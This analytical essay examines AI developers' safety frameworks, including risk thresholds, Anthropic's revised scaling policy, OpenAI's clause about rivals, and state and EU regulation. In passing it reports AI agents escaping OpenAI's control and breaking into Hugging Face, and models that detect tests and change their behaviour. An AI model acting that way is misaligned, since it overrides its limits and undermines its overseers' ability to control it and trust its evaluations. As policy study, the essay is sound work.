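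Three and a half weeks earlier, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that the company had not yet classified the model. OpenAI treated the doubt as a reason for caution and added controls at once. But when a developer cannot rule out a risk level, what it should do depends on how much doubt it is willing to accept.

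Suppose evaluators think there is a probability p that a model has crossed a threshold. Let M be the cost of missing a real crossing and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as dangerous makes sense when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once p passes 5 per cent. If the two would be equally bad, it should wait until p passes 50 per cent. A team that puts p at 20 per cent would therefore switch on protections in the first case but not the second, on the same test results. Developers rarely publish either p or the cut-off. Sceptics also point out that a false alarm costs the company sales, while most of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. A company that counts mainly its own losses will set the cut-off higher than the public would.

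Anthropic has decided uncertain cases both ways. It applied the stronger protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN threshold, but it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 despite some uncertainty. The doubt may have been much smaller for Mythos 5.1, but without a stated cut-off, a reader can't tell whether the company applied the same standard to both models.

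A mistaken judgement can also leave a safeguard switched off. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so staff no longer decide whether those runs need it.

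Developers reply that weak measurement makes judgement unavoidable, and some of the best evidence for this comes from researchers who want numerical limits. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to convert companies' thresholds into expected harm per year. They could build a model for cybersecurity, but many of its inputs were their own illustrative estimates. Their starting figure for worldwide cybercrime damage, about $500 billion a year, has a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biology, they found too little evidence to support any number. A developer that adopted a numerical limit today would still have to use judgement to choose the inputs, but stating them would at least let critics dispute them one at a time.

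### Thresholds and categories that move

OpenAI's 2023 framework graded models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category of risk, and the company could release only models that it graded Medium or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version dropped the Low and Medium levels, along with the combined grade for a model and its safeguards. OpenAI now grades capability alone, and can release a High model if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The change did not necessarily allow more releases, because a model graded High today might have been graded Medium after safeguards under the old system.

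The same revision removed persuasion from the tracked categories, which are the ones that can trigger required safeguards. No level of persuasive ability can now by itself hold up a model's release under the framework. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, including its rules on political campaigning. Under the criteria it published, a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest mark of the twelve companies for explaining such exclusions, but noted that it had not said which criteria the excluded categories fail. In August 2026, sixteen months after the change, Help Net Security still listed harmful persuasion among the framework's high-risk areas.

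Other companies have made similar changes. Google DeepMind's second framework set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The third framework refers only to "historical rates". The company also merged two cybersecurity thresholds into one. xAI published a draft with specific capability thresholds but left them out of the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Stelling and colleagues report this sequence without claiming to know the motive, but it fits what sceptics expect when a company can rewrite its own rules.

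Anterola and colleagues report that version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework described dangerous cyber abilities but did not define a threshold or safeguards for them, and that version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for those abilities, and it widened its cyber blocks for Opus 5.5. A company can add safeguards that no threshold requires, but it can also remove them without breaking a commitment.

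Developers answer that they wrote the early thresholds for models nobody had yet seen, and that keeping a bad threshold for consistency would make nobody safer. OpenAI explained that it had not used the Low and Medium levels in its day-to-day safety work. This reply is reasonable when a company explains its changes. Stelling and colleagues contrast unexplained edits at Google DeepMind and xAI with Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which removed its promise to pause unilaterally but came with a long public explanation. They recommend change logs so that outsiders can tell whether a change corrects a policy or weakens it.

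Constantin reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because the existing text, most of it from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Astra went on sale about two weeks later, while the old text was still in force.

### A worse rating and the same decision

In July 2026 Anthropic rated Opus 5's alignment risk, the danger from the model's own unintended aims, as "very low". In September it rated Opus 5.5's as "low". It released both. To a sceptic, it looks as if the company decided to release Opus 5.5 first and judged the risk acceptable afterwards, since its estimate of the danger had risen and it still released the model.

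Anthropic's framework makes it easy to justify releasing each new model, even as the absolute risk rises. The company asks whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, and a stronger model nearly always offers larger benefits. If benefits and risks grow together, the comparison can favour release every time. A fixed limit on risk would eventually stop these releases, even if the benefits still outweighed the risks.

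A "low" rating, however, may be well within what a reasonable regulator would allow, and a developer that stopped at any worsening could hardly release anything. The change also counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that picked its ratings to suit its releases would probably have written "very low" again, which was easier to defend. By publishing a worse rating, Anthropic gave its critics evidence they would not otherwise have had.

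The two releases cannot show whether the rating constrains Anthropic. A developer that refused to release any model rated worse than "low" would have released both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and so would a developer that released models regardless of their rating. Observers could tell which kind of developer Anthropic is only if a model were rated worse than "low", or if Anthropic announced beforehand which rating would stop a release.

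### Telling a rule from a rationalisation

Developers' most general answer to all four arguments is that they publish their reasoning, so anyone who distrusts it can check it. This has some force, because critics of a company that disclosed nothing would have to guess. OpenAI disclosed that it distrusted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, and explained why. Anthropic published both the old and new wordings of CB-2, which allowed Zvi Mowshowitz to object that the change had made CB-2 harder to reach.

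But checking is only part of accountability. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a standard account with three conditions: outsiders can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. System cards help with the first. Bloggers and researchers offer arguments, but they cannot make a developer answer them or delay a release. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and judged the laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. The ratings are Rost's alone, and Rost warns that the sample cannot separate the effect of weak institutions from the difficulty of overseeing very capable systems. Recent models can also detect a test and change their behaviour, so a company may publish its results in full and still mislead readers unintentionally.

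A requirement is a rule only if it sometimes forces a decision its author would rather not make. To show that it has such a rule, a developer would have to state, before seeing the data, which result would stop a release. For example, it could require a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. It could claim with 95 per cent confidence to meet that threshold after about 300 independent attempts without a success. If 28 of 2,000 attempts succeeded, the measured rate would be 1.4 per cent, and the developer would have to delay the release, improve the safeguard or amend the rule in public. Outsiders could see which it chose. If the requirement were only that safeguards be "sufficient", the developer could still release the model at 1.4 per cent, and perhaps at 4 per cent. The success rate is a crude measure of harm because it ignores which attackers get through, but a threshold set in advance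 would limit what the company could say afterwards.

It would also help if a second assessor, with the same evidence and no stake in the release, reached the same verdict. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum threshold with a shared measurement procedure. Companies often rely on private tests that outsiders may be unable to repeat.

OpenAI's handling of Astra met these standards only in part. The company had published the Critical threshold in April 2025, more than sixteen months before it classified Astra as Critical, and the classification was inconvenient for it. But the framework had no standard for Critical safeguards, so OpenAI chose the protections itself and judged them sufficient. It later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as it confirmed in November. This shows that its leaders will sometimes stop a release, but they could have done so without a framework.

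OpenAI now proposes to settle more in advance. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the plan to Pachocki's essay of 22 November, in which he asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggests perplexity as one measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower values are better. A value of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

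According to InfoCom, Pachocki concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its own code, and outsiders cannot verify them. A company could commit to a perplexity threshold years ahead and still be the only party able to tell whether its model had crossed it.

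## The case for commitments that depend on what rivals do

A limit that one developer sets for itself in advance restrains only that developer. Anthropic came to see this as a flaw in its framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the company's promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell short with new promises that depend partly on how other developers behave. OpenAI had added a different clause about rivals to its framework ten months earlier. Defenders of such clauses believe that a developer who stops alone loses its influence over the technology and leaves the field to less careful companies.

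### What a lone pause would achieve

Anthropic bases its argument on the total risk from all developers' models. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

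A company that keeps developing AI may also change how its rivals behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, but he gives no figures. He thinks the effect is strongest for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay in front, though he accepts that being in front also speeds up the whole field. He rules out a halt to AI development because he believes that developers can build AI safely and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

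Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that American laboratories and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead in AI. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. An American company that paused for four months would therefore probably lose ground to another American company first. China would be more likely to catch up if the pause were much longer or if every American company joined it.

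Even some supporters of a pause accept that one company can't do much by itself. A report summarised by Fudan University calls for laboratories in several countries to stop together, under the same conditions and with effective verification. It argues that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its broader safety aims.

Lawfare points to a weakness in this reasoning. Each laboratory might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Only one of them can be the most careful, so most of those who reason this way must be wrong. The argument also applies at any level of danger for as long as one careless rival remains. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory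 paused because, according to Lawfare, none could be confident that the others would follow.

### When a safeguard makes no difference

In the pharmacy example, the pharmacist's checks lost most of their value once a second shop sold the same pills to anyone. Two AI developers can put each other in that position. Imagine that A and B have equally capable models, and that 100 people try to misuse one of them, each choosing the model with the weaker protection. A safeguard stops 90 per cent of these people, and 1 per cent of those who get through succeed. If s(A) and s(B) are the shares that would get past each developer's protections, the expected number of successes is

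R = 100 × 1% × the larger of s(A) and s(B)

| Expected successes | B keeps its safeguard | B drops its safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguard | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A drops its safeguard | 1.0 | 1.0 |

While both models have safeguards, ten of the 100 people get through and expected successes are 0.1. If A drops its safeguard, all 100 use A's model and expected successes rise to 1.0. No attacker now uses B's model, so B can drop its safeguard too without raising the total. Neither developer can then lower the total by restoring its safeguard alone, but restoring both would prevent 0.9 expected successes.

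By marginal-risk reasoning, therefore, the first developer to drop its safeguard is at fault, but the second is not. The situation differs slightly from the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. A developer that cared only about total harm would never drop its safeguard first, because doing so adds 0.9 expected successes. The situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if dropping the safeguard brings in enough extra revenue to outweigh the developer's concern about that harm.

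The result that B's safeguard adds nothing depends on several assumptions. One is that every attacker knows which model has the weaker protection and can switch to it. If half of them stayed with B out of habit or ignorance, B's safeguard would still prevent 0.45 expected successes after A had dropped its own. Another is that the two models are equally capable. Suppose that 3 per cent of the people who got past B's protections would succeed, compared with 1 per cent for A. If B then dropped its safeguard, attackers would move to B's stronger model and expected successes would rise from 1.0 to 3.0. The argument that a company's safeguards make no difference is therefore weakest for the company with the most capable model.

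The example also treats A's decision as fixed. If there were a 20 per cent chance that A would follow when B restored its safeguard, B's decision would prevent 0.18 expected successes on average. Amodei's Race to the Top is a claim that this chance is well above zero. If he is right about it, marginal-risk reasoning understates the value of acting alone. (The example also covers only misuse. If a developer's own agents cause damage, a rival's carelessness does nothing to reduce it.)

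### From one promise to two lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This old pause commitment was based on the absolute risk from Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic now says it applied whether or not other developers did the same. A footnote made one exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to act.

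Anthropic gave three reasons for the 2026 rewrite. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the public case for other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to provide the protections that the old policy implied for more dangerous models. Anthropic gave the example of SL5, the highest level on the research organisation RAND's scale of security for model weights. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considered it "currently not possible" and thought that it would probably require help from the national security community.

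Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the later safety levels so that it could easily meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it divided the policy into a list of what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
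|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and brief policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4, one level below SL5 |
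| Automated AI research | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and externally reviewed risk reports | The same argument for state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

Anthropic's own commitments are close to its industry recommendations at the lowest threshold and far from them at the highest. It expects to meet its recommendation for known weapons continuously, but does not guarantee this. For automated AI research, it recommends that a developer keep even its own chief executive from misusing the models, but promises only projects that should help. It "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. The old policy required more of Anthropic as its models became more dangerous, but under the new one a growing part of the necessary protection depends on other companies and governments.

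### How the roadmap, reports and reviews work

The projects appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic must publish and keep up to date. Anthropic describes them as public goals on which it will openly grade itself, not as hard commitments. It may revise a goal, but says it will try not to lower one simply because it is falling short. It hopes the risk of public failure will force teams to put safety work ahead of more immediate commercial demands.

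One completed goal shows how Anthropic grades itself. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that would do at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Its deadline was 1 January 2027, and it said it had "moderate confidence" of success. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was demanding and had a fairly clear test. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, and its policy sets no penalty for missing a goal.

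If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry's systems is high, and it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals, its risk report must also compare their models and safeguards with its own, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It therefore has to give evidence for any claim that its rivals are worse. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must give their approval when the comparison plays a "major role", but there is no fixed test for when it does.

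External reviewers see the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its reasoning and their view of what it withheld from the public. The reviewers can embarrass the company but cannot stop it from proceeding. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and since April the Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers.

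METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the August report, shows how much such a review can add. Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2, the point at which the threshold might apply. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

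### Appendix A in three versions

Anthropic kept a duty to delay its work, but only in certain competitive situations, which Appendix A of the policy describes in three clauses. The clauses are worded identically in version 3.0 and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The introduction to the clauses changed once, and the definition that determines when two of them apply changed twice.

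| | Version 3.0, 24 February | Version 3.1, 2 April | Version 3.4, 8 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk | Unchanged | Unchanged |
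| A competitor has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Other situations | No statement | Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing | Unchanged |
| "Highly capable" model | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Could replace all Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI doubles the rate of progress expected without it | The doubled rate must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI |

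The first clause applies when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop another. The duty to delay is easier to end than to trigger, because it ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, even without clear evidence.

The second clause applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This condition is demanding because it covers every such competitor. If there were four, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be only 41 per cent. Anthropic would also need to know that they had met it, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies.

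Neither of the two clauses obliges Anthropic to delay if one rival has a highly capable model and weak safeguards, because Anthropic is then not clearly in the lead and its competitors are not all careful. This is the situation that worries people most, though a defender of the policy would answer that stopping alone does least good here. The third clause still applies, but it only requires Anthropic to make an effort. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in situations the clauses don't cover, without committing to do so.

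The changes to "highly capable" matter because they determine when the first two clauses can take effect. Suppose that AI progress would run at 6 points a year without AI's help, that it once ran at 14 for a sustained period, and that it now runs at 13. This meets version 3.1's test of doubled progress, because 13 is more than twice 6. Version 3.4 also requires at least twice the earlier rate of 14, or 28 points a year, so the model would not qualify. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a constant or slowing overall rate would not be good evidence of it. That reasoning is sensible, but the change still raises the bar for one route to the trigger.

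The policy's changelog lists no change to Appendix A in versions 3.2 or 3.3. The latest known version is 3.4. When Zinner checked Anthropic's policy page in November, the page's latest dated entry was the August risk report.

The clauses soon became relevant in practice. Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its share sale, that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or when it expected them, so it is unclear whether it "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, as the first clause requires.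 Even if it will, clear evidence of a lasting lead is hard to find, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary that cites the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. That part may not be Appendix A, because reaching the threshold also triggers Anthropic's own plans for security, record-keeping and testing. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". When Amodei announced on 30 November that the next model's training would start at least six weeks late, he described the delay as a proactive step towards a higher standard. That description fits the general statement added in version 3.1 at least as well as it fits either clause. Anthropic is not known to have declared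 that any of the three clauses applied.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

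The third condition turns marginal-risk reasoning into a rule. In the two-developer example, B would satisfy it after A had dropped its safeguard, because B dropping its own would add no expected successes. If half the attackers stayed with B, dropping the safeguard would add 0.45 expected successes, and B would not satisfy the condition. OpenAI would therefore need to know how readily attackers switch between models, which is hard to measure. The fourth condition would stop OpenAI from removing its safeguards altogether, but not from weakening them. If the rival blocked nobody, OpenAI could block half of attackers instead of 90 per cent and still be the more protective company. If several developers had the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards to slightly above the level of the least careful developer.

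When nobody knows what rivals are doing, OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it can show that circumstances have changed, while Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has good evidence about its competitors. Because good evidence is scarce, this difference could matter more than the wording of any single condition.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Safeguard requirements apply | No general duty to delay |
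| Effect of evidence about rivals | May loosen the requirements | May create a duty to delay |
| If the evidence is unclear | The requirements stay | Best judgement, with no clear duty |

OpenAI's clause covers requirements for safeguards, while Appendix A is only one part of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, and the plan has no equivalent of OpenAI's permission to weaken safeguards.

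GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, found that six companies consider risk relative to competitors. Fewer would lower a safeguard because of a rival. A developer might study other models only to find out whether dangerous help is already available elsewhere.

OpenAI is not known to have used its clause, and using it without saying so publicly would have broken one of the clause's conditions. OpenAI is also not known to have published the revised framework it announced in August, so the 2025 clause still applies.

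### Whether the old commitment was a promise

Zvi Mowshowitz and commenters on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, objected to the February rewrite. They argued that a promise that yields to pressure was never a promise, and that other people had relied on this one. A commitment to stop is valuable because it holds even when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. If the company can withdraw it once rivals make it inconvenient, the commitment was only a prediction of what the company would do in easy conditions.

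The complaint that people relied on Anthropic's promise is harder to answer than the complaint that the company changed its mind. Someone might have taken a job at Anthropic, or argued against stricter laws, because the company had promised to stop if necessary. The Race to the Top, as Amodei describes it, depends on recruits choosing Anthropic for its responsible practices, so it weakens if they learn that those practices can disappear. Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to stop if risks stay above a company's thresholds, with no exception for careless rivals.

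The criticism grew sharper as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from earlier commitments. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* (2026), the signatories included two Nobel laureates, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, and people on both sides of the argument over how fast AI should advance. Techkoll reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Someone with that view would see a promise that depends on what rivals do as an excuse to keep racing.

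Holden Karnofsky defends commitments that depend on rivals with the same argument he makes for loose wording in general, that rigid commitments can distort risk assessments. This is a reasonable case for flexible promises, but it doesn't explain why the flexibility should depend on competitors. A company could also avoid some of the distortion by having outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

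Anthropic defends the change by saying it had expected that, by the time models became very dangerous, the world would see the danger and governments would help coordinate a response, but this did not happen. It also restructured the policy openly, before reaching the levels at which it thought it could not comply, which was better than waiting until the promise was about to bind it. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and it could have written its expectations about governments into the original promise as conditions. The argument that a lone pause would do little good may be a sound reason not to stop, but it does not excuse Anthropic for having told people it would stop.

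Critics also disagree about how much to infer about Anthropic as a whole from the dropped promise. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the loss of unilateral commitments among reasons to doubt the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), says Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including strict biology filters, support for export controls and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these had substantial costs, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. A record of costly choices is evidence that a company will sometimes put safety before revenue, but it is harder for outsiders to plan around than a promise, because they can't predict the next choice from it.

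Amodei has since promised that Anthropic will pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems are safe and will remain under human control. He said this as the company's shares began trading on 19 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He attached no condition about rivals, so the promise is closer to the old commitment than to Appendix A. But he set no threshold, and Anthropic alone decides when it has enough confidence. The promise is also in tension with a policy in which the company says it cannot guarantee the safety of its most advanced models by itself.

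## The case for limits enforced from outside the company

People who favour outside limits doubt that a promise like Amodei's can last when the company alone judges whether the promise has been kept. They argue that a company will keep a costly safeguard only if it faces a penalty for dropping it or if its rivals must keep the same one. Amodei accepts part of this argument. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

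Suppose developers A and B use the same safeguard. Dropping it would save either company $50 million a year. If only one dropped it, that company would also take $250 million of business from the other, because some customers prefer a model with fewer refusals. The table shows how much A would gain or lose in each case, compared with both companies keeping the safeguard.

| A's annual gain or loss | B keeps its safeguard | B drops its safeguard |
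|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguard | 0 | −$250 million |
| A drops its safeguard | +$300 million | +$50 million |

Whatever B does, A is $300 million better off without the safeguard. A fine would change this only if its size multiplied by the chance that A has to pay it exceeded $300 million. If that chance were 50 per cent, the fine would have to be more than $600 million.

A rule that binds both companies also makes the safeguard cheaper to keep. If A keeps its safeguard while B drops its own, A ends up $300 million worse off than if both had dropped theirs. If both have to keep them, each is only $50 million worse off. A company can therefore sincerely want a law that forces it to do something it would not do alone. (If customers left a company that dropped its safeguards, the $300 million would shrink and smaller fines would be enough.)

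In a July 2026 open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees called for government support for an international effort. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the effort would develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Futures Project, a research group, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his September essay, in which he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

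### What existing rules require

According to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate frontier developers. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident and 30 days to publish and justify any material change to the framework. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to approve or stop a release.

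New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, a new state office will oversee them, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. Legislators first passed a bill that would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law omits that ban.

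The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can run its own evaluations and tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU's Code of Practice is one way for developers to show that they comply. Those who sign it set their own criteria for acceptable risk in advance and promise to go ahead only if a model meets them, though the Commission can find the criteria inadequate. However, developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, and a recall does little good once people have downloaded the model's weights.

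On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that it creates no new legal requirements. Each company agreed to monitor its models, empower an internal team to check its controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

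| | Main requirement | Can an official stop a release? | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework | No | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework | No | New state office and Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU, AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes | European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
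| White House Accord | Four layers of internal and external checks | No | Outside auditor and board committee | No legal penalty |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion. In the example above, that would deter A from dropping its safeguard if A had more than a 20 per cent chance of paying it. The same company would earn enough to cover California's $1 million fine in about ten minutes. The state would have to prove more than 300 violations to cancel out A's gain.

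Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. Audits make it harder for a company to hide that it broke a promise, but they can't make up for weak promises unless the auditor can apply another standard.

### Following a framework and meeting a standard

A law requiring developers to follow their own frameworks would make their promises binding without setting what they must promise. A developer that promised a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent would break the law by releasing a model at 1.4 per cent, while one that promised only "sufficient" safeguards might comply at 4 per cent. The law would punish the safer of the two, and companies would learn to write vaguer frameworks. Under a set standard, both would have to meet the same figure, but regulators would need evidence to justify it. Anterola and colleagues found that, for biological weapons, this evidence is still too thin to support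 any figure.

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of exploiting this difference. He says it wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and concludes that the company is willing to submit one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic did publish a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and said that the scaling policy would remain its voluntary framework. OpenAI also covers its legal duties in a separate document.

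That doesn't prove that either company tells regulators one thing and does another. A company might keep a separate voluntary policy so that it can set ambitious goals without breaking the law each time it misses one. Whatever the motive, SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its compliance framework, but not promises that appear only in its scaling policy. The law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk still limits what the company can say about its wider policy.

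Older laws may reach further. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state's Department of Justice alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, yet missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders against OpenAI.

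A court order could change how OpenAI tests its models even if the fines were trivial. But the case began four months after the break-in, and the state depends on OpenAI for much of its evidence. OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that it did not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, CBS News). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

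### Embedded evaluators as a test

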